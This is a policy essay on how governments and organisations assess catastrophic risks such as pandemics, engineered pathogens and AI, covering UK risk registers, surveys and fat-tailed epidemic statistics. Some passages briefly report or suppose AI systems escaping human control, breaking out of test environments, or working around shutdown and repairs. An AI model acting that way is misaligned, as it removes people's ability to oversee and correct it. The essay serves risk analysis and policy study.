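The Forum's survey measures what a well-connected group of people are worried about. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in a year to rank first in the two-year outlook, after a period of trade disputes. Over the same year, the two-year severity score of every environmental risk fell. The climate had not become safer, so respondents' attention had probably moved elsewhere. Answers also varied by age, with respondents under 30 ranking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 10th over ten years, while the whole group ranked them 20th.

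A government that wants international support for pandemic preparation might find it useful to know that the people it needs to persuade rank infectious diseases 27th. But the rank is not evidence that pandemics are a minor danger. British officials, who estimate likelihood and impact separately, rate a pandemic among the most serious risks they assess.

One of the Forum's questions did mention catastrophe. It asked respondents to choose a description of the world's outlook, and the most pessimistic option was "stormy", with global catastrophic risks looming. Eight percent chose it for the next two years and 19% for the next ten. The options set no minimum death toll for a catastrophe, so these respondents may have been thinking of anything from a deep recession to human extinction.

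### Reports devoted to catastrophe

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity that the investor László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, publishes reports only on catastrophic risks. In 2015 it published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, in which Pamlin and Armstrong listed twelve dangers to civilisation, or possibly to all human life. They hoped to encourage international cooperation and more use of risk assessment methods.

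The news site Common Dreams (2015) reproduced the list, which put a global pandemic among current risks and AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among emerging ones. Natural and engineered disease could therefore fall under separate headings. The other entries were extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse, a major asteroid impact, a supervolcano, bad global governance in the future, and a category for uncertain risks. The foundation warned that extremely intelligent AI systems "could not easily be controlled", according to The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015).

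Three years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) still had chapters on AI in general, pandemics, and biological and chemical warfare. The latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), is much narrower. It no longer has a chapter on pandemics, and covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. The foundation describes these as "five of the biggest risks", which leaves room for others, although its adviser Orback, in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, presents them as today's "most threatening" ones.

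Garcia's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* is about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. She argues that such systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, that enemies can hack or mislead them, and that their speed leaves people little time to think. She considers their use in the command of nuclear weapons the most serious long-term danger, and fears "machine-driven escalation spirals" that people start but cannot stop. A nuclear war that began this way could be a global catastrophe. In her scenario people lose control of a war, which is different from losing control of an AI system that works around attempts to shut it down.

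The chapter on weapons of mass destruction, by Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is mostly about nuclear weapons. In a short passage on chemistry and biology, he says that research in these fields is vital to health, but that faster technical progress and wider access to tools, materials and expertise increase the risk of mistakes and deliberate misuse. He adds that treaties move too slowly to keep up. The Global Challenges Foundation then devotes several pages to how conflicts involving cyber attacks, satellites and AI could escalate to nuclear war, but gives no comparable account of how an engineered outbreak might begin or how far it might spread.

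The foundation's 2026 edition leaves out roughly the same dangers as the national registers do, although the foundation has none of the usual constraints on a national risk assessment. It can look as far ahead as it likes, and does not have to score risks on a grid or name a department responsible for them. The omission suggests that official methods are not the only reason these dangers are left out. But one charity's choice of chapters is weak evidence about governments, and may simply reflect which specialists it invited or its aim of improving global governance. Its 2015 and 2018 reports also show that it was once willing to include these dangers.

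### Nuclear war in United Nations documents

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of existential risk. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The remaining 30 covered all other topics, including AI, disease, volcanoes and existential risk in general.

Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN, which already acts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects, was paying too little attention to other risks. They urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes. The UN's work on near-Earth objects shows that governments can cooperate on a very rare danger, even one that has never in recorded history caused a disaster near the scale they fear.

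The count is weaker evidence. Diplomats have discussed nuclear war as a threat to humanity for decades, so they readily call it "existential". They can write at length about pandemics or biological weapons without using the word, so a low count does not prove that little work has been done on those risks. The figure is also out of date. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* describes a 2021 report in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up existential risk. In 2023, the UN's disaster office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential.

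### A survey of national security practitioners

The Forum's respondents come from many fields, and few are likely to have worked on AI or biological weapons. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed a more specialised group for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The 111 respondents included current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. About 87% had worked for the US government, and more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

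The respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. When they ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked for probabilities, as surveys of forecasters and AI researchers do but the Forum does not. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Respondents thought mass death was much less likely. Only 26% gave a chance of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%.

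Many of them evidently think AI could escape human control without killing millions of people. The 33% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and may include events as limited as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. Several such incidents became public soon after the survey closed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure they would have influenced the results.

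The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI, so the answers may not represent American security officials in general. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and personal recommendations, and fewer than a third of invitees completed the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that they may have attracted people with a particular interest in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

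In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general highlight one headline result, that a majority of respondents already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and their own limit, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Among those asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a figure.

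Even fewer people, about 25, chose to answer the biological part, and most of them were specialists in weapons of mass destruction. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development or would do so within two to three years, and 52% thought that it favours attackers over defenders. If three respondents changed their minds, either figure would move by about 12 percentage points. Respondents also disagreed about what AI's ability to design pathogens means in practice, since some thought that producing and spreading a pathogen would remain the hard part.

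## What inquiries and officials' testimony show about why extremes are excluded

Governments rarely publish their reasons for leaving a risk out of an assessment, but British officials had to give some of theirs in public when a House of Lords committee questioned them during the Covid-19 pandemic. The committee heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the national risk assessment. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), found that the assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks, looked only two years ahead, dealt poorly with failures that spread from one system to another, and was needlessly secret.

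The committee had some sympathy with the critics from the start. One member, Lord Rees, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and another, Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher there. But much of the useful evidence came from the officials defending the system.

### How officials came to expect 100 deaths from a coronavirus

In the national risk register of 2017, officials gave pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases", which included new coronaviruses, the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. They estimated that an influenza pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while a new disease could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report, its chair, Lord Arbuthnot, put the British death toll from Covid-19 at about 211,000, more than 2,000 times the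 register's highest estimate for a new disease.

In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessment, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, explained that planners expected outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, SARS and MERS to end quickly, as they had over the previous 20 years. Covid-19 matched neither the entry for these diseases nor the one for pandemic influenza. People without symptoms could spread it, which planners did not expect of pandemic influenza, and they had assumed that an influenza vaccine would arrive within four to six months. They had therefore never seen lockdowns and border closures as an appropriate part of the plan.

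Hargreaves said that officials had not ignored any significant minority warning them about coronaviruses. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, disagreed, citing academic papers available in 2017 which suggested that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. Hilton's evidence drew on interviews with twelve current and former civil servants. Those who discussed the 2017 estimates thought them justifiable given what was known at the time. Most of the interviews took place before Covid-19, so hindsight can't explain the weaknesses they described. But the sample was small, and Hilton was also working for Lord Rees on the campaign to have the committee set up.

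Some officials had imagined a large coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016 they ran Exercise Alice, which simulated one caused by MERS, and afterwards they had questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing. The estimate of 100 deaths appeared in the register 19 months later.

A better scenario might not have been enough either. Officials also rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, during Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. According to the House of Lords committee, the government had not acted on the central lessons when Covid-19 arrived. Influenza had been at or near the top of the list for a decade, so a high ranking does not guarantee preparation. This is a reason to expect less from merely adding AI or engineered pathogens to a register.

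The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its July 2024 report on preparedness that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied on a single reasonable worst-case scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned mainly to cope with its effects rather than to stop the disease from spreading. Hallett recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. Britain's error was not unusual, since Kohler found that Covid-19 exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the national assessments he compared.

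### The rule against very unlikely events

Officials exclude risks that fall below a minimum likelihood. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that the assessment was "not a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie". He said that before 2005, people in planning meetings would list every horror they could think of, and their prejudices would drive the plans. A threshold forces them to produce evidence. His example of a risk right on the boundary was a large meteor strike, which officials had left out because they were limited in how far they could assess it and plan for it. He thought some of the more extreme risks were better left to academics.

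According to Hilton, officials listed only risks with an annual chance above 1 in 100,000. A catastrophe with a 3% chance of happening in a century has an annual chance of about 1 in 3,300, which is 30 times that threshold. Anyone who accepted that estimate for an engineered pandemic would have to include it.

But the rule only works if assessors can estimate the likelihood. Hilton objects that officials must exclude some risks based on very speculative figures. For loss of control of AI, one expert might give a chance of 1 in a million a year and another 1 in 500. The risk would be excluded under the first estimate and easily qualify under the second, so the decision would depend on which expert the officials asked.

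Lord O'Shaughnessy asked Hargreaves how well the process handled risks without a recent precedent, such as AI. Hargreaves replied that officials used trends, horizon scanning (a systematic search for emerging dangers) and conversations with academics as well as historical data. He accepted that there was "probably a tendency to think about what has happened before". He did not say how officials had assessed AI.

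Officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although Hilton points to records from the 1700s that showed such an event was highly probable. In this case they seem to have relied on recent memory rather than on the threshold for including risks.

### A worst case that planners can manage

A risk may pass the threshold even if its most extreme versions do not. The House of Lords committee described the reasonable worst-case scenario as falling somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one, and said that choosing it is a subjective judgement. Hilton found that officials had chosen the influenza scenario partly by asking what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for".

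This makes sense for a hospital manager, who gains little from a plan that no hospital could carry out. But officials then use the same scenario to compare the size of different risks. If they set the severity of a pandemic by what the health service could handle, they will leave out a pathogen that kills a fifth of the people it infects. Ministers could still do a lot about such a pathogen, for example by tightening checks on orders of synthetic genetic material, but they would be less likely to see the need.

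The five-point impact scale hides the same differences. Hilton calculated that if officials had extended it beyond 5 in the same steps, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8. Each extra point would represent about five times as many deaths, and a pandemic that killed a tenth of the British population would score 10.

### The two-year horizon

Until 2019 the assessment covered the next five years. Officials then cut this to two years and, according to Hilton, removed much of the longer-term thinking. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that they made the cut because officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period, and because planners can improve their response to most emergencies within two years.

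Lord Rees replied with the example of protective clothing, which was scarce early in the pandemic and which a government can store for ten years or more. If a pandemic has a 5% chance of starting in any year, the chance is about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. The ten-year figure is the one that matters when deciding whether to buy a ten-year stockpile. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

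Hargreaves's second reason holds for a flood, since a council can buy pumps and train staff within months, but it is less convincing for AI. Two years might be long enough to write an emergency plan, but probably not to negotiate an agreement with other governments or redesign services so they can run without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also told the committee that a risk can go from unlikely to likely very quickly, and called the failure to recognise this a "significant blind spot". A short horizon would do less harm if officials reassessed such risks often, but at the time they updated the whole assessment only every two years.

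Hargreaves also defended leaving long-term dangers such as climate change to policymakers, as the government now does with chronic risks, but admitted that it could have drawn the line elsewhere. Outsiders can examine a lot of the work on climate change, because the government publishes a separate risk assessment and an independent statutory committee reports to Parliament on progress. Ministers have described the science department's AI risk register only in outline, so moving AI out of the national assessment has left Parliament with much less to check.

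### Who owns the risk

The department that owns a risk must also prepare for it, and its minister answers for the result. This arrangement often works. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 16 June, Hargreaves described how the environment department used rehearsed plans to lead the response to Storm Christoph that year without disrupting the work on Covid-19. He conceded that the arrangement works less well for emergencies that involve the whole of government. Charlotte Pickles, who ran the think tank Reform, told the committee that the education department had no specific policy for a pandemic, although any severe pandemic was likely to affect schools.

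For some risks, no department is clearly responsible. Lord Arbuthnot asked about the strategy for satellite positioning and timing, which phones, banks and emergency services depend on. He said that no ministry wanted to be responsible for it or, more likely, to pay for it. Hargreaves replied that the Cabinet Office would keep the work going until it found a department to take it over. This arrangement is useful, but it only covers risks that somebody has already identified.

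The science department keeps the AI risk register, but the department that understands a technology may not be the one that can manage an emergency involving it. If an AI system had spread through banks, hospitals and power companies, the people able to disconnect it would answer to several ministers and many private firms. Responsibility for an engineered pathogen could pass between health officials, the police and the intelligence services while they worked out whether the outbreak was an accident or an attack.

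Hargreaves told the committee in 2020 that his unit did not formally audit departments' preparedness plans, although it put pressure on a department when it had concerns. In July 2019, the government had also disbanded the ministerial group that oversaw its 2018 strategy on biological threats. One of the strategy's 48 pages dealt with implementation. Opi Outhwaite, a legal scholar, told the House of Lords committee that officials had implemented very little of it by the time Covid-19 emerged.

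### Planning for consequences instead of causes

Ministers and officials often say that a register is a planning tool and not a prediction. Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible in 2021, told the House of Lords committee that its main purpose was to show people what to prepare for. Several critics of the system also favoured planning for common consequences. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 27 January, Simon Harwood of Cranfield University pointed out that an enemy weapon and a solar storm could both disable navigation satellites, and a backup system would help in either case.

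The best argument for leaving exotic risks off the list is probably that general plans can deal with consequences that many risks share. Such plans cover a power cut caused by an AI system and much of what hospitals would need in an engineered pandemic. But their scale still depends on the list. The House of Lords committee explained that officials take the common consequences of the listed risks, note the largest plausible scale and duration of each, and base their planning assumptions on these. If no listed scenario involves millions of deaths, the general plans will not allow for them.

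The committee also found that officials mostly assessed risks one at a time, which would lead them to underestimate any disaster that disrupts several services at once. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor who models infrastructure, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team tested led to failures in other systems. Flooding threatens 15% of British homes directly, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk of flooding. Researchers can model such connections for pipes and cables, as Hall has done. An AI system that deliberately worked around repairs would be harder to model, because its behaviour would change in response to what people did.

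Planning for consequences also does little for prevention, which usually depends on the cause. Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, thought the assessment's main weakness was that officials used it to manage disasters and clear up afterwards, and not enough to prevent them. When Lord Arbuthnot asked for examples of prevention, Hargreaves cited the poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. Because chemical attacks had been prominent in the assessment, the government already had the specialist capabilities it needed. The assessment was useful in that case, but for responding to the attack rather than preventing it.

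A government can't rely on response alone for the most extreme risks. If a pathogen spread faster than any health service could treat people, or an AI system could no longer be shut down, most useful measures would have to be in place already.

### Secrecy

Nine expert groups reviewed parts of the assessment, but the House of Lords committee found that even their membership was not readily available. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that checks the natural hazards, said some of those bodies lacked the security clearance to review the whole process. After reading the restricted version, the committee's members concluded that much of it did not need to be secret.

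Hargreaves replied that the process already drew on many outside experts, and that most of the roughly 130 risks also appeared in the public register. Officials also share the classified assessment with local emergency planners. David Blagden, an Exeter academic and one of the system's sharper critics, told the House of Lords committee that governments should not publish their vulnerabilities, such as how somebody might hack a nuclear power station.

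The argument for secrecy is strong for engineered pathogens, because a detailed scenario could give an attacker ideas. But officials could publish an estimated death toll and a rough likelihood without describing how to make the pathogen. The argument for secrecy is weaker for loss of control of AI, where there may be no attacker to inform, although details of how a particular system could escape its safeguards might still be sensitive.

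Private assessment also makes errors harder to find. Hilton could criticise the coronavirus estimate only because the government had published it, and gave officials credit for doing so. If officials have a secret estimate for an AI catastrophe that is just as inaccurate, very few people could notice.

### Political incentives

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament. A government that pays to prepare for it will probably leave office before the preparations are needed. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, told the House of Lords committee that no government has an incentive to prepare for such an event, and that voters may regard the spending as waste.

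The Treasury's rules add to the problem by discounting future benefits, so a pound saved in 20 years counts for less than a pound saved now. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, considered this method unsuitable for disaster preparation, which is effectively a form of insurance. The committee cited research finding that measures to reduce disaster risk return about four times their cost on average. That average comes from more familiar disasters, so it is a poor guide to the return on preparing for an AI catastrophe.

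Hargreaves answered that politics enters only after officials have finished the assessment, when ministers decide what to spend. If he is right, short-term politics can explain why Britain neglected risks on the list but not why others were missing from it. Hilton's interviews suggest that politics and assessment are not fully separate. Some civil servants said that decision-makers would engage only if presented with a concrete and imminent risk, and others suspected departments of exaggerating or understating risks to change their priority. An official who knows this has little reason to spend months on a scenario for loss of control of AI.

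Blagden described almost the opposite incentive. His 2018 paper, *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment*, listed nine flaws, and he told the House of Lords committee that one of the most serious was governments' fear of being proved wrong. This fear leads them to add more risks or define them so broadly that almost any event would fit. The published list grew from 15 categories in 2010 to 20 in 2015 and 38 in 2020. One 2015 category was "instability overseas", and "terrorism" could mean anything from a single murder to a nuclear attack on a city.

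By this argument, a government could add "AI" to its register and learn nothing about catastrophe, as happened with the World Economic Forum's single AI item. Blagden's criticism also counts against adding every danger Hilton thinks is missing, since a list that covers everything sets no priorities. The committee tried to satisfy both of them. It wanted a shorter document organised around common consequences, plus a small separate list of risks that are very severe or need specialised plans.

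### What the government changed

The committee recommended assessing risks over five years, and over 15 years for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks. It also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience to audit departments. In the UK Government's *Government Response*, ministers agreed to bring back a ministerial committee on threats and hazards. The minister who replied to the House of Lords debate *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) said that by January 2023 the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part", and that outside experts had challenged the latest assessment much more than before.

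Officials have since gone back to assessing non-malicious risks over five years. They also no longer assume in the register's pandemic entry that the disease will be influenza, which was their mistake before Covid-19. But they have not published an assessment of the likelihood and impact of the most severe risks over 15 years, and most entries in the register are still based on one reasonable worst case.

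The House of Lords has since appointed another committee, on national resilience, which was due to report by 30 November 2026. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) of 12 March records the committee's first witnesses, who included two directors from the National Audit Office, which examines government spending. The Hazards Forum argued in its submission that existing plans suit a world in which risks were more predictable and easier to separate. The earlier committee had reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

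## The statistics of extreme events and the effect of cutting them off

British officials leave out risks below a minimum likelihood, and for most other risks they plan for a worst case that excludes highly unlikely extremes. The excluded events make up a tiny part of the expected loss for some hazards and about half of it for others, depending on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

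### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often describe fat-tailed hazards with the Pareto distribution, which gives the probability that an event, once it happens, is larger than some size x:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a

Here X is the size of the event, such as the number of deaths, and m is the smallest size the formula covers. The fraction m / x is raised to the power a, the tail exponent.

Suppose m is 1,000 deaths. If a is 2, events ten times as large are 100 times rarer, so one event in a million kills more than a million people. If a is 1.1, events ten times as large are only about 13 times rarer, so one event in 2,000 kills more than a million.

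When a is above 1, the average size of an event is m × a / (a − 1). The average size of the events above some cut-off c is c × a / (a − 1). Multiplying the second average by the probability of exceeding c, and dividing by the first, gives the share of the expected loss that comes from events larger than c:

Share = (c / m)^(1 − a)

With a cut-off of a million deaths, the two exponents give very different results.

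| | a = 1.1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per event | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| Events with over a million deaths | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| Their share of the expected loss | 50% | 0.1% |
| Their share if no event can kill over 8 billion | 37% | 0.1% |

The formula allows for events that kill more people than exist, so the last row excludes them. When a is 1.1, one event in 2,000 still accounts for 37% of the expected loss, down from 50%.

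If a is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about catastrophic losses describes a related problem. Capping the number of deaths makes the average finite, but it then depends heavily on the cap and on the few largest events.

### What a cut-off leaves out

If a hazard with a = 1.1 kills at least 1,000 people once every ten years on average, and deaths are limited to 8 billion, the expected loss is about 880 deaths a year. Officials who ignored every event above a million deaths would count only about 550 of them.

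Excluding events below a minimum likelihood has a similar effect. If officials applied the annual threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Hilton described to different sizes of this hazard, they would ignore events with more than about 4.3 million deaths, which account for 29% of the expected loss. If the exponent a were 2 and the hazard struck just as often, they would ignore events with more than 100,000 deaths, which account for only 1% of the expected loss. Officials therefore need some idea of the exponent to know whether the rule is harmless.

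A fat-tailed hazard can also have a much larger expected loss than a thin-tailed one with the same reasonable worst case, so ministers who compare hazards by their reasonable worst cases may spend money on the wrong one.

### Why past averages are usually too low

Averaging the losses from past events avoids the need to choose an exponent, but the average is usually too low. With a = 1.1, a record of 72 events has only a 3.5% chance of including any with more than a million deaths, so most records lack the events that contribute a large part of the expected loss. The few records that include a giant event have averages that are far too high. These errors would balance over a very large number of records, but a government has only one record.

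The record of extreme disasters can change quickly. Boyd and Wilson put the deaths from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti at about 200,000 each. At the end of 2019, an analyst would have counted these among the worst disasters of the century. Covid-19 then killed about 35 times as many people as any one of them, even by the official count of about 7 million.

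### How a risk matrix hides size

Officials usually publish a risk's position on a grid instead of its expected loss. The top impact band on the British grid has no upper limit, so every event in the Pareto example would score 5 for deaths, whether it killed 2,000 people or two billion.

The lower bands cause errors too. In a 2008 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that risk matrices can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Under the British bands, for example, a hazard with a 6% chance of killing 45 people scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while one with a 4% chance of killing 190 people scores 3 for both. The first hazard looks worse on the grid, but its expected loss is 2.7 deaths, compared with 7.6 for the second.

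Cox found that such errors are most serious when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox proved that in some of these cases, a decision-maker who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. The proof does not show that this happens often, but floods, earthquakes and epidemics all follow the pattern of many small events and few large ones, so the warning applies to much of a national register. These faults come from the grid itself, however people read it.

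In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2022), an early version of their *Risk Analysis* article, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks, labelled A to F, to test the assumptions behind national assessments. When they plotted the risks by likelihood and impact, B, D and F appeared close together in the highest-priority area. But expected deaths from D were 20 times those from B, a difference that a reader of a coloured grid would miss.

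Boyd and Wilson then ranked the six risks by expected deaths while varying four assumptions: the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. This shows that a government can change its priorities without learning anything new about the hazards. It doesn't show how often real rankings would change, because they chose the six risks as a demonstration.

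In a simpler, invented example of how this happens, one hazard causes 100 expected deaths every year. Another causes none for 30 years and then 400 a year, as a new technology might.

| Assumptions | Steady hazard | Later hazard | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 | 0 | Steady |
| 50 years, no discounting | 5,000 | 8,000 | Later |
| 50 years, 3% discount rate | About 2,570 | About 2,450 | Steady |

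Boyd and Wilson propose replacing the matrix with a ranking by expected harm, once the public and experts have agreed on the scenarios, the period and the discount rate. This would make the assumptions visible and remove the matrix's arbitrary bands. But this ranking requires estimating the average loss, which is hard when most of that loss comes from events missing from the record.

### What the record of epidemics shows

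Epidemics have the longest record of any hazard relevant to engineered pathogens. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the start of Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death caused 39% of all the deaths in the list, and the three deadliest epidemics together caused nearly three-quarters.

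One of Cirillo and Taleb's tests tracks the ratio of the largest event to the sum of all events as the record grows. If the distribution has a finite average, this ratio should eventually shrink towards zero, but in the epidemic data it doesn't. They then fitted a curve to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and obtained an exponent of about 0.6, low enough to imply an infinite average if deaths had no limit.

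Deaths cannot exceed the world population of 7.7 billion, so they first transformed the data with a formula that barely changes the recorded death tolls but stretches values near that limit towards infinity. They fitted the curve to the transformed data and then converted the result back. This raised the estimated average from 13.9 million to 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, and from 4.9 million to 7 million for all epidemics. By their estimate, the simple average of the record was therefore about 30% too low.

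Contagion plausibly explains such a fat tail, because each infected person can infect several others. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail even though the number of deaths has a fat one. If the total growth of an outbreak, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows an exponential distribution, the death toll follows a Pareto distribution exactly. Because modest differences in growth become enormous differences in deaths, a single predicted death toll can mislead. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), many early Covid-19 forecasts took this form, and such forecasts describe a fat-tailed process poorly even when they look reasonable.

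Cirillo and Taleb checked whether poor historical records could explain their result. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with between one and seven epidemics removed. The exponent stayed below 1 in every copy. But having so few large epidemics creates much more uncertainty. They acknowledge that their standard error is large enough for an exponent above 1 to be plausible, though they consider it less likely.

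Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found the evidence inconclusive. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows part of a bell curve, fitted the data equally well. When Corral applied Cirillo and Taleb's main tests to simulated sets of 72 log-normal epidemics, the results looked the same as those from the real data, so the tests can't determine which distribution is right.

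Corral also found that the estimated exponent depended on where the tail was assumed to begin. It was 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths and 0.45 for those above about 360,000, and it exceeded 1 for the very largest. A true Pareto tail should give a roughly constant exponent, whereas a log-normal tail produces this kind of rise. The method both studies used to estimate the exponent assumes a Pareto tail, so it always gives a positive answer.

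The list is also incomplete. Between 735 and 1485, it contains only one new epidemic, the Black Death. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that it omits. Removing epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for these gaps, because historians are more likely to have recorded the largest epidemics.

Corral reserves "fat-tailed" for distributions that behave like a Pareto distribution at very large sizes, which excludes the log-normal, but extreme events can dominate the expected loss under either. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the average final toll in the historical data is 21 million. Under Corral's log-normal fit it is 109 million, and under a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit it is infinite. The dispute is about how to extrapolate beyond the worst known epidemic, and neither position justifies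 officials in ignoring the extremes.

### How often large epidemics occur

Officials also need to know how often epidemics happen. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) examined 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which had a known death toll. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments ended many later epidemics. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year.

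Epidemic intensities followed a curve with a Pareto-like tail and an exponent of about 0.71. The number of new epidemics varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues kept the shape of the curve fixed and let the frequency change. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 91 years at the time it struck, but only once in 400 years at the rate of new epidemics seen from 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends, the interval would fall to 127 years.

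Marani and colleagues' best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in a lifetime, which they take to be 100 years. They assumed that Covid-19 would have caused eight times as many deaths worldwide if governments had not restricted its spread. Modelling had suggested an increase of up to that size for some countries. With this adjustment, the average interval between such pandemics is 209 years, which gives the 38% chance. At Covid-19's actual intensity, the average interval is 59 years and the lifetime chance is about 82%.

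In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that the average wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity is less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year. An annual chance of 1 in 12,000 would easily pass the threshold Hilton described. But no epidemic in their data came close to killing most of humanity, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the observed range. Corral's objection applies here too, since a different curve could fit the observed epidemics and give a very different estimate for extinction-scale ones. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the figures here are from the original versions.

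Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues argue in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that historical records alone can mislead when events are rare, governments underreport deaths, or the underlying risk is changing. They instead simulated many possible outbreaks, accounting for how diseases pass from animals to people and how travellers spread them. They estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, and a 2–3% annual chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19. Over five years that chance is about 10–14%, which falls within the 5–25% band that British officials chose for a pandemic. Historical records and simulations agree reasonably well for pandemics of this size, and officials have a defensible basis for estimating their probability.

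### Why the record does not transfer to engineered pathogens

None of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics came from an engineered organism, and Marani and colleagues' analysis ends decades before anyone could make one. The historical frequency mostly reflects how often people catch new diseases from animals and how easily those diseases spread. The frequency of engineered outbreaks would depend on how many people can make a dangerous pathogen, how many of them want to release it and how often laboratories have accidents. The number of people who can make such a pathogen could grow within a few years as tools improve.

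The severity could differ too. An attacker might choose a pathogen that resists existing treatments, or release it in several cities at once. But modern laboratories can identify a pathogen and begin work on a vaccine far faster than anyone could in 1918. Corral notes that old epidemics spread under such different conditions that their statistics have limited use today, even for natural diseases.

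Madhav and colleagues left out both deliberate releases and laboratory accidents. Including them would have required modeling the capabilities and strategies of terrorist groups and the safety practices of particular laboratories. Partly for this reason, they describe their totals as a lower bound. A government that used the 2.5 million figure for all pandemics would be treating the risk from engineered pathogens as zero.

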